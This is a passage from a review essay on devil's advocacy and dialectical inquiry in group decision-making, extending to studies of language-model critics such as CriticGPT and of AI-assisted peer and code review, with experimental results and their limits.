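The experiment also found that criticism can widen people's thinking in one area while narrowing it in another. People who read a written critique came up with more strategic alternatives than those who read the expert's plan alone or with a counterplan. But they proposed fewer alternatives for functional areas, such as marketing or finance, than people who got no help. On video, the plan alone and the plan with a counterplan, rather than the critique, led to fewer functional alternatives than no help.

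Dialectical inquiry did not work well with real planners either. In 1980, Cosier and Aplin mailed a case and a committee report to planners at the charity United Way of America, who each wrote a plan in response. Some received a plan and counterplan, as in dialectical inquiry. Judges consistently gave their plans low ratings and thought the plans were far too cautious. Simko was not surprised, because each planner had worked alone and had nobody to argue with.

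The main objection to this whole series of experiments is that they left the debate out of dialectical inquiry. In Mason's version, each side attacked the other's assumptions, but in Cosier and Schwenk's, people received two documents, neither of which criticised the other. The devil's advocacy group did get a critique, so the experiments compared criticism with an alternative plan more than they compared two forms of argument. Schwenk came close to testing this in 1982 by giving some students both a critique and a counterplan. Simko reports that this combination and the critique alone both did better than the counterplan alone and the expert's plan alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the criticism.

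The order in which people read the material may also have affected the results. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs of such an effect in an experiment and concluded that it raised serious doubts about how earlier studies had set up both methods. If the counterplan always comes last, nobody can tell whether people responded to its content or its position. Cosier (1980), in *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance*, had already found that the order in which people faced three decision-making contexts mattered. Over all three contexts, Cosier found no significant difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry.

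### Groups that had to argue

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested the methods on groups that argued face to face. According to Simko, MBA students analysed a business case by dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus discussion. Management teachers and researchers then scored each group's recommendations and the assumptions behind them. Both conflict methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to light, which is what Mason had designed it to do.

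However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together, and more accepting of the group's decision. Managers who have to carry out a plan together might reasonably accept a somewhat worse decision for these benefits. A person who only has to accept or reject an AI's output has less reason to make that trade, although reviewers who dislike arguing with a critic may stop using it.

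Tung and Quaddus distinguish conflict over the issue, which helps a group understand its task, from personal conflict, which distracts from it. This distinction may explain why better decisions would leave people less satisfied. Supporters of devil's advocacy argue that it should cause less personal conflict than dialectical inquiry, because a critic without a rival plan has less to defend. The experiments with groups only weakly support this claim.

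In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) compared each group's work with that of its average member and its best member, to test whether the groups had done better than their members could have done alone. Consensus groups did not significantly beat even their average member. Groups that used either conflict method did, on both recommendations and assumptions. Dialectical inquiry groups also beat their best member on both, and devil's advocacy groups beat theirs on recommendations. Beating the best member is the harder test, because a group could beat its average member by letting its ablest member decide. The conflict groups must have added something, perhaps by correcting mistakes that even their best member made.

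Most of these participants were students, who may be easier to influence than people with years of experience. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) therefore followed groups of fast-rising middle managers over several decisions. As with students, both conflict methods led to better decisions than consensus and to more rethinking of people's own assumptions, but members accepted their group's decision less. The two conflict methods did not differ. With practice, groups became faster and made better decisions under all three methods, and their members reacted more favourably. So a single session may make a critic seem less useful and more annoying than it would be to people who work with it regularly.

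The scores are open to question because nobody carried out the recommendations, so the judges could only rate how good they seemed. A plan that has been argued over may come with a fuller defence, and judges may reward the defence even if the plan would fail. An AI output revised in response to a critic could impress a reviewer for the same reason.

### Letting a market keep score

Business games avoid this problem because simulated customers and competitors determine how well a plan does. Chanin and Shapiro divided 200 final-year business students into 51 firms that competed to make and sell a product over twelve simulated quarters. In firms that used the dialectical method, three vice-presidents each wrote a plan based on different assumptions, debated the plans, and agreed on a joint one with the president. In devil's advocacy firms, a planning group presented a plan, management criticised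 it, and the firm settled on a final version. Control firms decided however they liked.

Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both seemed to help. Firms using dialectical inquiry earned an average return on investment of 14.4%, compared with 12.2% for control firms. Firms using devil's advocacy made a profit of $808,000, compared with $438,000 for control firms. Dialectical firms sold more than devil's advocacy firms, but the two did not differ consistently. However, the researchers assigned whole classes to a method, so a difference between classes could be mistaken for a difference between methods.

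In a follow-up study, Chanin and colleagues randomly assigned 24 teams to methods. They replaced the control condition with two other procedures. In the nominal group technique, members write down ideas separately, discuss them in turn and vote. In the study's version of the Delphi method, members submit plans separately, receive a summary of everyone's answers, and never argue in person.

| Method | Teams in the top half of their market | Average return on investment | Average profit |
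|---|---|---|---|
| Dialectical method | 6 of 6 | 16.1% | $363,000 |
| Devil's advocacy | 3 of 6 | 13.8% | $240,000 |
| Nominal group technique | 2 of 6 | 13.6% | $218,000 |
| Delphi | 1 of 6 | 9.4% | $83,000 |

This is the opposite of what Cosier had found. Devil's advocacy did no better than the nominal group technique, which involves no organised conflict, and the dialectical method beat both. The dialectical method's advantage may come partly from having several people write plans independently, which makes their errors less likely to coincide. But teams using the nominal group technique also began with independent ideas and did worse, which suggests that the debate also helped.

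The results are fragile because only six teams used each method. Chanin and colleagues claim that the dialectical method significantly outperformed devil's advocacy on all five performance measures, but their p-values for profit and market share are 0.078 and 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Teams also competed in the same markets, so one team's success could have caused another's failure. The researchers warned against sweeping conclusions and thought the game might be too simple to test strategy properly.

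Later games also favoured dialectical inquiry. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments, one with undergraduates and one with experienced managers, in which dialectical inquiry put firms in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Satisfaction with dialectical inquiry was also higher. Simko's experiments, with undergraduates, MBA students and managers, compared consensus with dialectical inquiry and a new variant called dialectical exchange. Both dialectical methods outperformed consensus. Dialectical exchange did about as well as dialectical inquiry, but its groups felt much less conflict, so at least some of the conflict in these procedures seems avoidable.

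### Groups that met through computers

AI critics usually deliver their objections as text on a screen, and some later experiments presented human arguments the same way. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, gave a business case to groups that met in person or by computer. Groups with devil's advocacy considered more solutions and chose a better recommendation than groups with dialectical inquiry or only an expert's plan. Computer groups considered more solutions than groups that met in person and liked the process better, but they needed more rounds of voting to agree and were no more satisfied with the decision.

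Other computer experiments gave less clear results. Tung and Quaddus summarise three from the early 1990s that compared both conflict methods with consensus. In one, both methods led to more valid assumptions, and in another only dialectical inquiry did. The third found no difference in the assumptions but better recommendations with both methods. None of the three found a significant difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Tung and Quaddus then ran an experiment with 37 groups on how members handled conflict. Both methods again did better than consensus, but the results were mixed on which of the two was better.

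The benefit may disappear when a group never meets in person. Fjermestad (2005), in *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches*, studied groups whose members worked in different places and communicated only by computer. Dialectical inquiry groups thought they had evaluated the problem more deeply than consensus groups, but their decisions were no more effective. As with Cosier's MBA students, people's impressions of the help they got did not match its effect.

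Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these techniques in the fifty years after Mason's proposal. Case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, whereas experiments favour devil's advocacy. This is partly because the studies differ in whether people take part in the argument or only receive its results. In several of the experiments that favoured devil's advocacy, people were given documents to read, while dialectical inquiry did well in games where people wrote and defended their own plans. A person who reviews an AI's output with an AI critic normally reads a critique rather than taking part in the argument, so the experiments that used documents are probably the better guide. They suggest that a counterplan without criticism adds little.

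The type of task also matters. Tung and Quaddus cite 1993 work by Murrell and colleagues in which high-conflict procedures such as devil's advocacy improved decisions in disjunctive tasks, where the group succeeds if one member finds the answer. These procedures harmed decisions in additive tasks, where members' contributions add up and time spent arguing reduces the total. They made no difference in conjunctive tasks, where the group does only as well as its weakest member. Looking for a serious fault in a program or a contract is mostly disjunctive, because only one person or critic needs to find it, provided that the decision-maker recognises that the fault is real.

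## Does it matter whether the critic means what it says?

People think more openly about an objection when they believe the person raising it really disagrees with them than when they know someone asked for it. AI critics also object on instruction. But the experiments comparing sincere and requested objections measured how people thought and searched for information, not how often they made the right decision. It is therefore unclear how much sincerity affects whether a reviewer correctly accepts or rejects an AI output.

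### The same arguments under two labels

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, had doubted devil's advocacy for years before testing it in 1998. Nemeth describes the experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ranged from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favored an amount below $150,000.

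The messages participants received from the others were preprogrammed. After the first ballot, each participant learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. The remaining member, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high sum. Some participants took B's dissent to be sincere, while others were told that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases.

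Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts, separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced sincere dissent had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the low figure they had started with. Psychologists call this bolstering, and these people seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

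This result compares an advocate with a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't show that an advocate is worse than having no dissenter. Balanced thinking also isn't always better, since a person whose first view is correct has good reason to defend it. The case can't show whether balanced thinking led to better decisions, because pain and suffering have no correct dollar value.

Perhaps participants discounted the advocate only because they didn't know what B really thought. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with groups of four that discussed a management problem over eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same prewritten comments in every condition, and only what the group knew about the dissenter varied.

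| Condition | What the group knew about the dissenter's own opinion | Had the experimenter asked for dissent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere dissent | It matched the arguments | No |
| Advocate, opinion unknown | Nothing | Yes |
| Advocate who disagreed with the role | It matched the majority's view | Yes |
| Advocate who agreed with the role | It matched the arguments | Yes |

Participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had heard sincere dissent came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in any other condition. Results did not differ among the three kinds of advocate, even between one who openly believed every argument and one who openly believed the opposite.

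The sincere dissenter and the advocate who agreed with the role held the same opinion and used the same words, and the group knew it. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role, and this removed the benefit. Nemeth thinks people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the mind of someone who is acting, and because playing a part shows no courage. The experiment didn't test these explanations separately. It did show that dissent doesn't have to be sincere as long as the group believes it is, since the "sincere" dissenter was an accomplice with a script.

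### Groups that really disagreed

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied real disagreement in three-person groups formed from 201 employees and managers of companies and public organisations. In some groups, all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and some didn't.

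The researchers tested whether groups would look mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. For example, a committee might ask for a report on the good roads near its preferred factory site but not for one on the risk of floods. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because people feel less certain after hearing a colleague disagree, and so look at both sides.

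Unlike Nemeth, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not hold the arguments constant. People who prefer another option have their own reasons for it, whereas a devil's advocate has to invent some. The result may therefore show that real dissenters argue better, rather than that sincerity matters in itself.

Real and assigned dissent can also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment in which three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. People in this position often put more money into a losing choice they have already backed. This tendency was weaker in groups whose members disagreed at the outset and who also appointed a devil's advocate. The experiment did not involve AI, but by analogy, an AI critic might help most when a reviewer already has doubts or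 two reviewers disagree.

### Why assigned criticism could still improve plans

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which devil's advocacy led to better plans and predictions, a benefit Schwenk also found in a 1990 meta-analysis, because the two lines of research used different comparisons. Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt compared devil's advocacy with real or apparently real dissent, while Cosier, Schwenk and Schweiger mostly compared it with an unopposed expert's plan or a consensus discussion. Sincere dissent could therefore be best, assigned criticism second and no criticism worst. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite both kinds of finding as evidence that some conflict is useful. In the studies they cite, teams whose members disagreed beforehand made better decisions, and individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who didn't.

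The measures differed too. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues looked at the search for information, while the older experiments mostly scored recommendations, prediction errors or profits. Someone who thinks of ten original solutions may still choose a bad one. Bolstering is not open-minded, but it can lead people to repair a plan. For example, an executive who spends a meeting defending the plan for a second bicycle factory may notice that the loan is too large and reduce it.

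A fairer search for information should help people decide well. Klocke (2007) reviews evidence that groups make better decisions when they process more relevant information. In one of the studies, business students who analysed problems more carefully did better in a simulation. This is only a correlation, as more capable groups may both analyse problems more carefully and perform better.

Reviewers have a narrower task than Nemeth's participants. Someone checking the `/safedir` program doesn't need many original ideas, as long as they notice that `/safedir-old` gets through. If the program is sound, thinking more about possible faults doesn't help and may lead the reviewer to reject it. Nemeth holds that sincere dissent stimulates thought even when the dissenter is wrong. That makes it attractive in a brainstorming session, but less so in review, where the critic may be wrong most of the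 time.

It may also matter whose view the critic attacks. Participants defended their own view of the case when Person B attacked it. In the older experiments on paper, the critique attacked an expert's plan, which readers had no personal reason to defend. A reviewer checking an AI's output is usually more like those readers, at least until they have made up their mind.

### Is an AI critic sincere?

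When a developer has told a critic to find faults, reviewers can't tell from its objections whether it believes them, just as they can't tell a lawyer's own opinion from the case the lawyer argues. Whether language models have opinions is disputed, but reviewers can ask the more practical question of whether the critic would have objected even if the output had been sound.

The critic in the earlier example objected to 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones, so an objection multiplied the odds of a fault by four. Suppose the developer now instructs it to object to every output. An objection then no longer changes the odds. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, the chance of a fault is 10% both before and after the critic objects. The reviewer can still learn something from the content of the objection, but the fact that the critic objected is no longer evidence of a fault.

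A critic that is free to report no faults provides both kinds of evidence. In this limited sense it is closer to a sincere dissenter than a critic that must object, although both follow instructions. Reviewers need to know whether the critic had to object, because a compulsory objection deserves less weight than a voluntary one.

A model's tone can also change without its answer changing. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers steered language models towards the character of a sceptic by altering the models' internal activity. In one example, a user posed as the philosopher John Locke and asked Google's Gemma model to evaluate Locke's view of knowledge. The unaltered model flattered the user and agreed, while the steered model wrote that it must "respectfully disagree". But when Gemma had to choose between two fixed answers, it chose the same one with and without steering. This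 single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean that a firmly worded objection may reflect how a developer set up the critic more than any difference in its assessment.

Language models avoid some of the problems of human advocates. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises research finding that people argue less persuasively for views they don't hold, and that their colleagues may dislike or isolate them for constantly objecting. A model can argue fluently for either side and risks nothing. But if Nemeth is right that dissent is effective partly because it takes courage, this lack of risk is also a disadvantage.

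### Language models as devil's advocates

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a defendant's profile and a prediction by an AI model called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat, and decided by majority vote. In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the chat as devil's advocate and argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's initial view. Some versions posted three short criticisms at the start, and others kept responding during the discussion.

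RiskComp was right in about 56% of the cases that groups discussed, so an advocate that always opposed it was wrong more often than right. Even so, groups whose advocate kept arguing against RiskComp made more accurate decisions than groups with no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about seven percentage points. This is weak evidence. The p-value was 0.047 in a study that compared four kinds of advocate on three measures, so one such result could easily be chance. No kind of advocate significantly reduced groups' reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong.

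Advocates that attacked the majority's view had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. This fits the idea that people defend their own opinions more than a machine's. But the difference in accuracy between the two targets was only marginally significant (p = 0.064), and Chiang and colleagues offer other explanations, such as unconvincing arguments from the model.

One advocate's objection, that RiskComp might be biased against Black defendants, was very close to the truth. The researchers had deliberately left Black defendants with relatively few prior crimes out of RiskComp's training data, and RiskComp was right about only 37.5% of such defendants in the experiment. Participants couldn't have discovered this from their practice cases, in which every Black defendant had many prior crimes, so they had no good way to tell a correct objection from a stock complaint about AI.

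Many participants answered the advocate's questions, and some called them interesting. But when it repeated itself, some decided to ignore it, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Members of the most accurate groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and to their teammates' information.

A group may also value an AI advocate because it makes someone who already disagrees less isolated. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors an ambitious one, and seniors could decide whether the junior deserved a bonus. In one of two discussions, a model posted a counterargument to the emerging consensus about every eight messages.

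Juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale. One said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Their sense of safety in speaking up rose from 3.67 to 4.08, which was not statistically significant. A senior reported increasingly ignoring the model as the discussion went on, and a junior thought it better to save the energy if the decision would be the same anyway. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the model improved decisions.

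In a follow-up study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), some juniors could send their objections privately to the model, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own. The model also posted counterarguments it had generated itself, so that nobody could tell which were the junior's. This was meant to protect juniors, but their sense of safety was lower in these discussions (3.17) than in discussions without AI (4.25). Juniors watched seniors dismiss points they had really wanted to make. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

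Seniors dismissed some sincere dissent because it seemed to come from a machine, which is almost the reverse of Nemeth's experiments, where people took scripted dissent seriously because they believed it was sincere. But the researchers never posted the same message under a human name for comparison, so seniors might have ignored the juniors anyway. Seniors also complained that the model's position shifted with the group's consensus, which made it look merely contrary. The follow-up reports 96 participants, but it is probably not an independent replication of the 2025 experiment. The two appear to share participants, because the juniors' safety scores with the model's own counterarguments have the same mean and standard deviation in both papers.

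The best evidence of better decisions comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 138 three-person groups did a hiring task with three candidates. Each member had some private information about the candidates, and only groups that combined this information could identify the best one. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members to contribute, and suggested an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the groups without the model.

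The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it had no independent basis for preferring the alternatives it raised. It could still help by getting people to say what they knew. However, the researchers didn't test the devil's advocate messages separately, and the summaries or the prompts may account for most of the gain. Groups with the model were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from agreeing more often rather than judging better. A person reviewing an output alone has no colleagues with private information, although an objection may remind them of something they already know.

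### Checking an objection or dismissing it

One view is that a critic's sincerity is irrelevant because an objection can be judged by its content. A file in `/safedir-old` gets past the program's test whether a worried colleague, an assigned advocate or a model that complains about everything points it out, and one test run confirms it. On this view, Nemeth's results are weak evidence about code review, because participants had no comparable way to test an argument for higher compensation and had to judge it partly by who was making it.

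The opposing view is that people often dismiss an objection before they check it. A reviewer who knows that the critic has to say something has an excuse to skip even a one-minute test. Nemeth's identical scripts are good evidence that a label alone can change how people think about an argument. The seniors' remarks suggest that "it's an AI" can be such a label, though interview remarks are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

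Each view is plausible for a different kind of objection. If a critic supplies a failing input, the critic's sincerity should matter little as long as the reviewer runs the input. If an objection has no quick test, the reviewer will probably look into it only if it seems serious. Participants had no way to test the objection about RiskComp's bias.

Dismissal can be useful, because it also protects reviewers from false objections. Suppose that presenting a critic as sincere makes reviewers respond twice as strongly, doubling their gain when it is right and their loss when it is wrong. The break-even point would stay the same, so presenting a critic as sincere would help only if the critic already improved accuracy. With the earlier gain of 10 points and loss of 20, a critic that is right 90% of the time would add 14 points of accuracy instead of 7, while one that is right 60% of the time would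 subtract 4 points instead of 2.

None of these experiments gave reviewers the same true and false objections under different labels and then scored their decisions, so the size of the effect in AI review is unknown. Developers can still give reviewers an honest reason to take objections seriously by letting the critic report that it found no problems and telling reviewers how often it does so.

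## Do AI critiques help people find more errors?

People who review with an AI critic usually report more faults than people who review alone, and they reject some of the critic's false objections. It is less certain that they find more of the serious faults or make better decisions. In most studies, researchers scored only the written review. Where they also measured what happened after the review, the benefit was small or absent.

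### Training a critic on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built CriticGPT, the critic that flagged the `/safedir-old` problem. CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family and is far weaker than current critics, but the study is still worth knowing in detail because it compared people alone, the critic alone, and people who started from the critic's comments.

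Training a critic on human feedback requires people to judge which critiques are good, but they often can't tell whether an obscure claim about a program is true. To avoid this problem, the researchers had contractors add a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written. In one example, a function that should make several separate lists instead repeats a single list, so changing one changes them all. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

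The same contractor then read four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it identified the planted bug, missed any other serious problem, included a trivial complaint or included a made-up one, and they also gave it an overall score. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the overall scores, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model rated highly.

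Contractors wrote critiques of programs, either from scratch or starting from a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. Those who started from CriticGPT's comments often left them unchanged or deleted them, but less often added new ones. Other contractors then scored the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

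Contractors using CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than contractors alone. They also invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself, though more than unaided contractors. On bugs that ChatGPT had made naturally, scorers preferred the assisted critiques to the unaided ones about 60% of the time, and CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided ones about 63% of the time. The contractors seem to have helped CriticGPT mainly by deleting false objections, since they didn't make the critiques any more complete than CriticGPT's own.

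AI critics may help contractors find more errors partly by getting them to write longer reviews. Contractors working without a critic wrote fewer comments, and McAleese and colleagues think this explains more of their poor performance than gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs.

### Catching more bugs and inventing more

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include false or trivial claims. For example, CriticGPT's full critique of the `/safedir` program included, besides the valid objection, complaints that the program opens files only for reading and that its error messages could reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstated how serious these complaints were.

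They built a search method that lets a developer choose how far to go in either direction. The search forces the critic to start by quoting a passage of the program, and generates four possible continuations. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best two. It then makes the critic quote another passage in each, and so on for four rounds, which produces 28 critiques. The search finally picks the critique with the highest value of

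reward score + length bonus × number of highlighted passages.

A developer can get fuller critiques, with more false objections, by raising the length bonus for each highlighted passage, without retraining the critic. Suppose a short critique has a reward score of 2.0 and highlights two passages, while a longer one scores 1.4 and highlights five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. The settings OpenAI tried gave averages of two to five highlighted passages per critique.

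Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques with fewer false and trivial objections than similarly complete critiques from CriticGPT alone, at any setting.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for training models. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later code critic, proposed a way to value a single comment: the chance that it is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a real bug wastes an hour if nobody catches it, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth making if its chance of being right is above about 21%. A comment on a spelling mistake that would save two minutes isn't worth a five-minute check, even if it is certainly correct.

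Better critics can reduce both missed errors and false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole code base, caught more real bugs than GPT-5 and raised fewer false alarms. But a critic that misses few errors may still raise far too many false alarms. Farrag cites a 2026 test in which twelve current models reviewed computer chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, yet the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

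### What the critique scores left out

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran a version of it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they lowered the rating this much only 6% of the time.

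This comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. The 24% refers only to answers the critic faulted, while the 6% seems to refer to "flawless" answers in general. If the critic picked out the worse answers, contractors would have marked more of them down even without reading a critique. McAleese and colleagues also report no independent check that the lower ratings were right, and a persuasive false objection can lower a rating. The critic was probably still useful for deciding which answers to look at again. If the ratings were right, a contractor would have to reread about four answers the critic faulted to find a bad one, compared with about 17 picked at random.

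A larger gap is that the main experiments scored critiques rather than decisions. Contractors did not have to accept or reject the programs, and OpenAI did not train one model on judgments made with the critic and another on judgments made without it. McAleese and colleagues say this training comparison would have been ideal but was too expensive. They assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, the models trained on their judgments will be better. They say this could fail if the critic removes some human biases but introduces consistent new ones that the trained model picks up.

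In a smaller experiment, the researchers asked contractors to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run any code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not significantly improve their choices. The critic was an early version without the search method, and the researchers suspect that it could not spot the bugs, so the result is only limited evidence about stronger critics. Still, it shows that a critic trained to find bugs may not help people choose correctly.

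### AI reviews of scientific papers

In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists judged whether criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals were correct. If a criticism was correct, the scientists rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. The study included three AI critics, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code.

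| Source of the criticisms | Correct | Average significance if correct | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI critics' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the top-rated referee's, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On all three standards together, GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated referee, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that referee.

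The limit of five criticisms per paper may have helped the AI critics because it gave them a reason to leave out small points, although Kim and colleagues regard it as a handicap. Human referees made almost nine criticisms on average. Significance is also partly a matter of taste, and two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

Researchers in a large trial at an AI conference were less positive about this. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that they preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, but found the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues and contain technical errors. Nearly half (49.4%) agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught. Among authors, 34.4% agreed that it had raised important points the human reviews left out, while 37.6% disagreed.

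Adding more AI critics helps, but probably less than adding more people. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two AI critics, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human referees. All three AI critics together raised only 46% of the points the humans had made. Pooling did much better in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, where Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. In the seven errors they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. However, Litvak did not count false objections, and a pooled list would include those from every system.

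### Reviewing with and without AI help

These comparisons of AI and human criticisms don't show how people respond to an AI's criticisms. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who did 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted faults in the programs, such as duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors. The developers did some reviews alone and started others from a review written by GPT-4.

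Developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults, whether or not they started with an AI review. The AI reviews already identified 42% of the faults on average, so developers who started with one found few more themselves. They mostly commented on lines the AI had pointed out. Developers who worked alone commented on a wider range of lines, 484 in total compared with 371 for those who had an AI review.

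Developers reported an average of 11.8 issues with AI help and 7.7 without it. But two other developers rated the AI's additional points less serious than the planted faults, at an average of 1.6 out of 3 compared with 2.2. Developers kept an average of 89% of the AI's points, which suggests either that most were valid or that people seldom deleted weak ones. Reviews took an average of 56 minutes with AI help and 42 without, though this difference was not statistically significant.

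Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers look at the AI review only after finishing their own, but developers may not like this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers there mostly preferred to get the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code.

A larger trial also found no benefit from AI help. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results of a published social science study, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Teams with ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without it (91% and 94%), but found significantly fewer major coding errors. The teams used ChatGPT as a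 general assistant, not as a critic that listed faults. Some may have spent time writing prompts instead of reading code.

The researchers ran these sessions in 2024, and Tufano and colleagues also used a model from that period. Current critics find many more bugs, so people who use them may do better.

The figures that companies publish on newer critics are encouraging but don't come from controlled comparisons. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of code changes at Anthropic that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted its own AI reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, engineers marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a false objection without marking it, and more comments don't necessarily mean that fewer bugs get through. Trębacz and colleagues report that 52.7% of their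 critic's comments inside OpenAI led the author to change the code. They also report fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix, which is a more relevant measure, but they give no figures for it and had no comparison group.

### Better notes, but not clearly better care

Trials in clinics have gone further in measuring results. The clinicians used a critic to check their own work rather than an AI's output, but they still had to decide which objections to accept. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (health workers with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes in the background and raises a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the tool ran on GPT-4o and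 quotes an officer who credits it with catching a child's illness that she would otherwise have missed.

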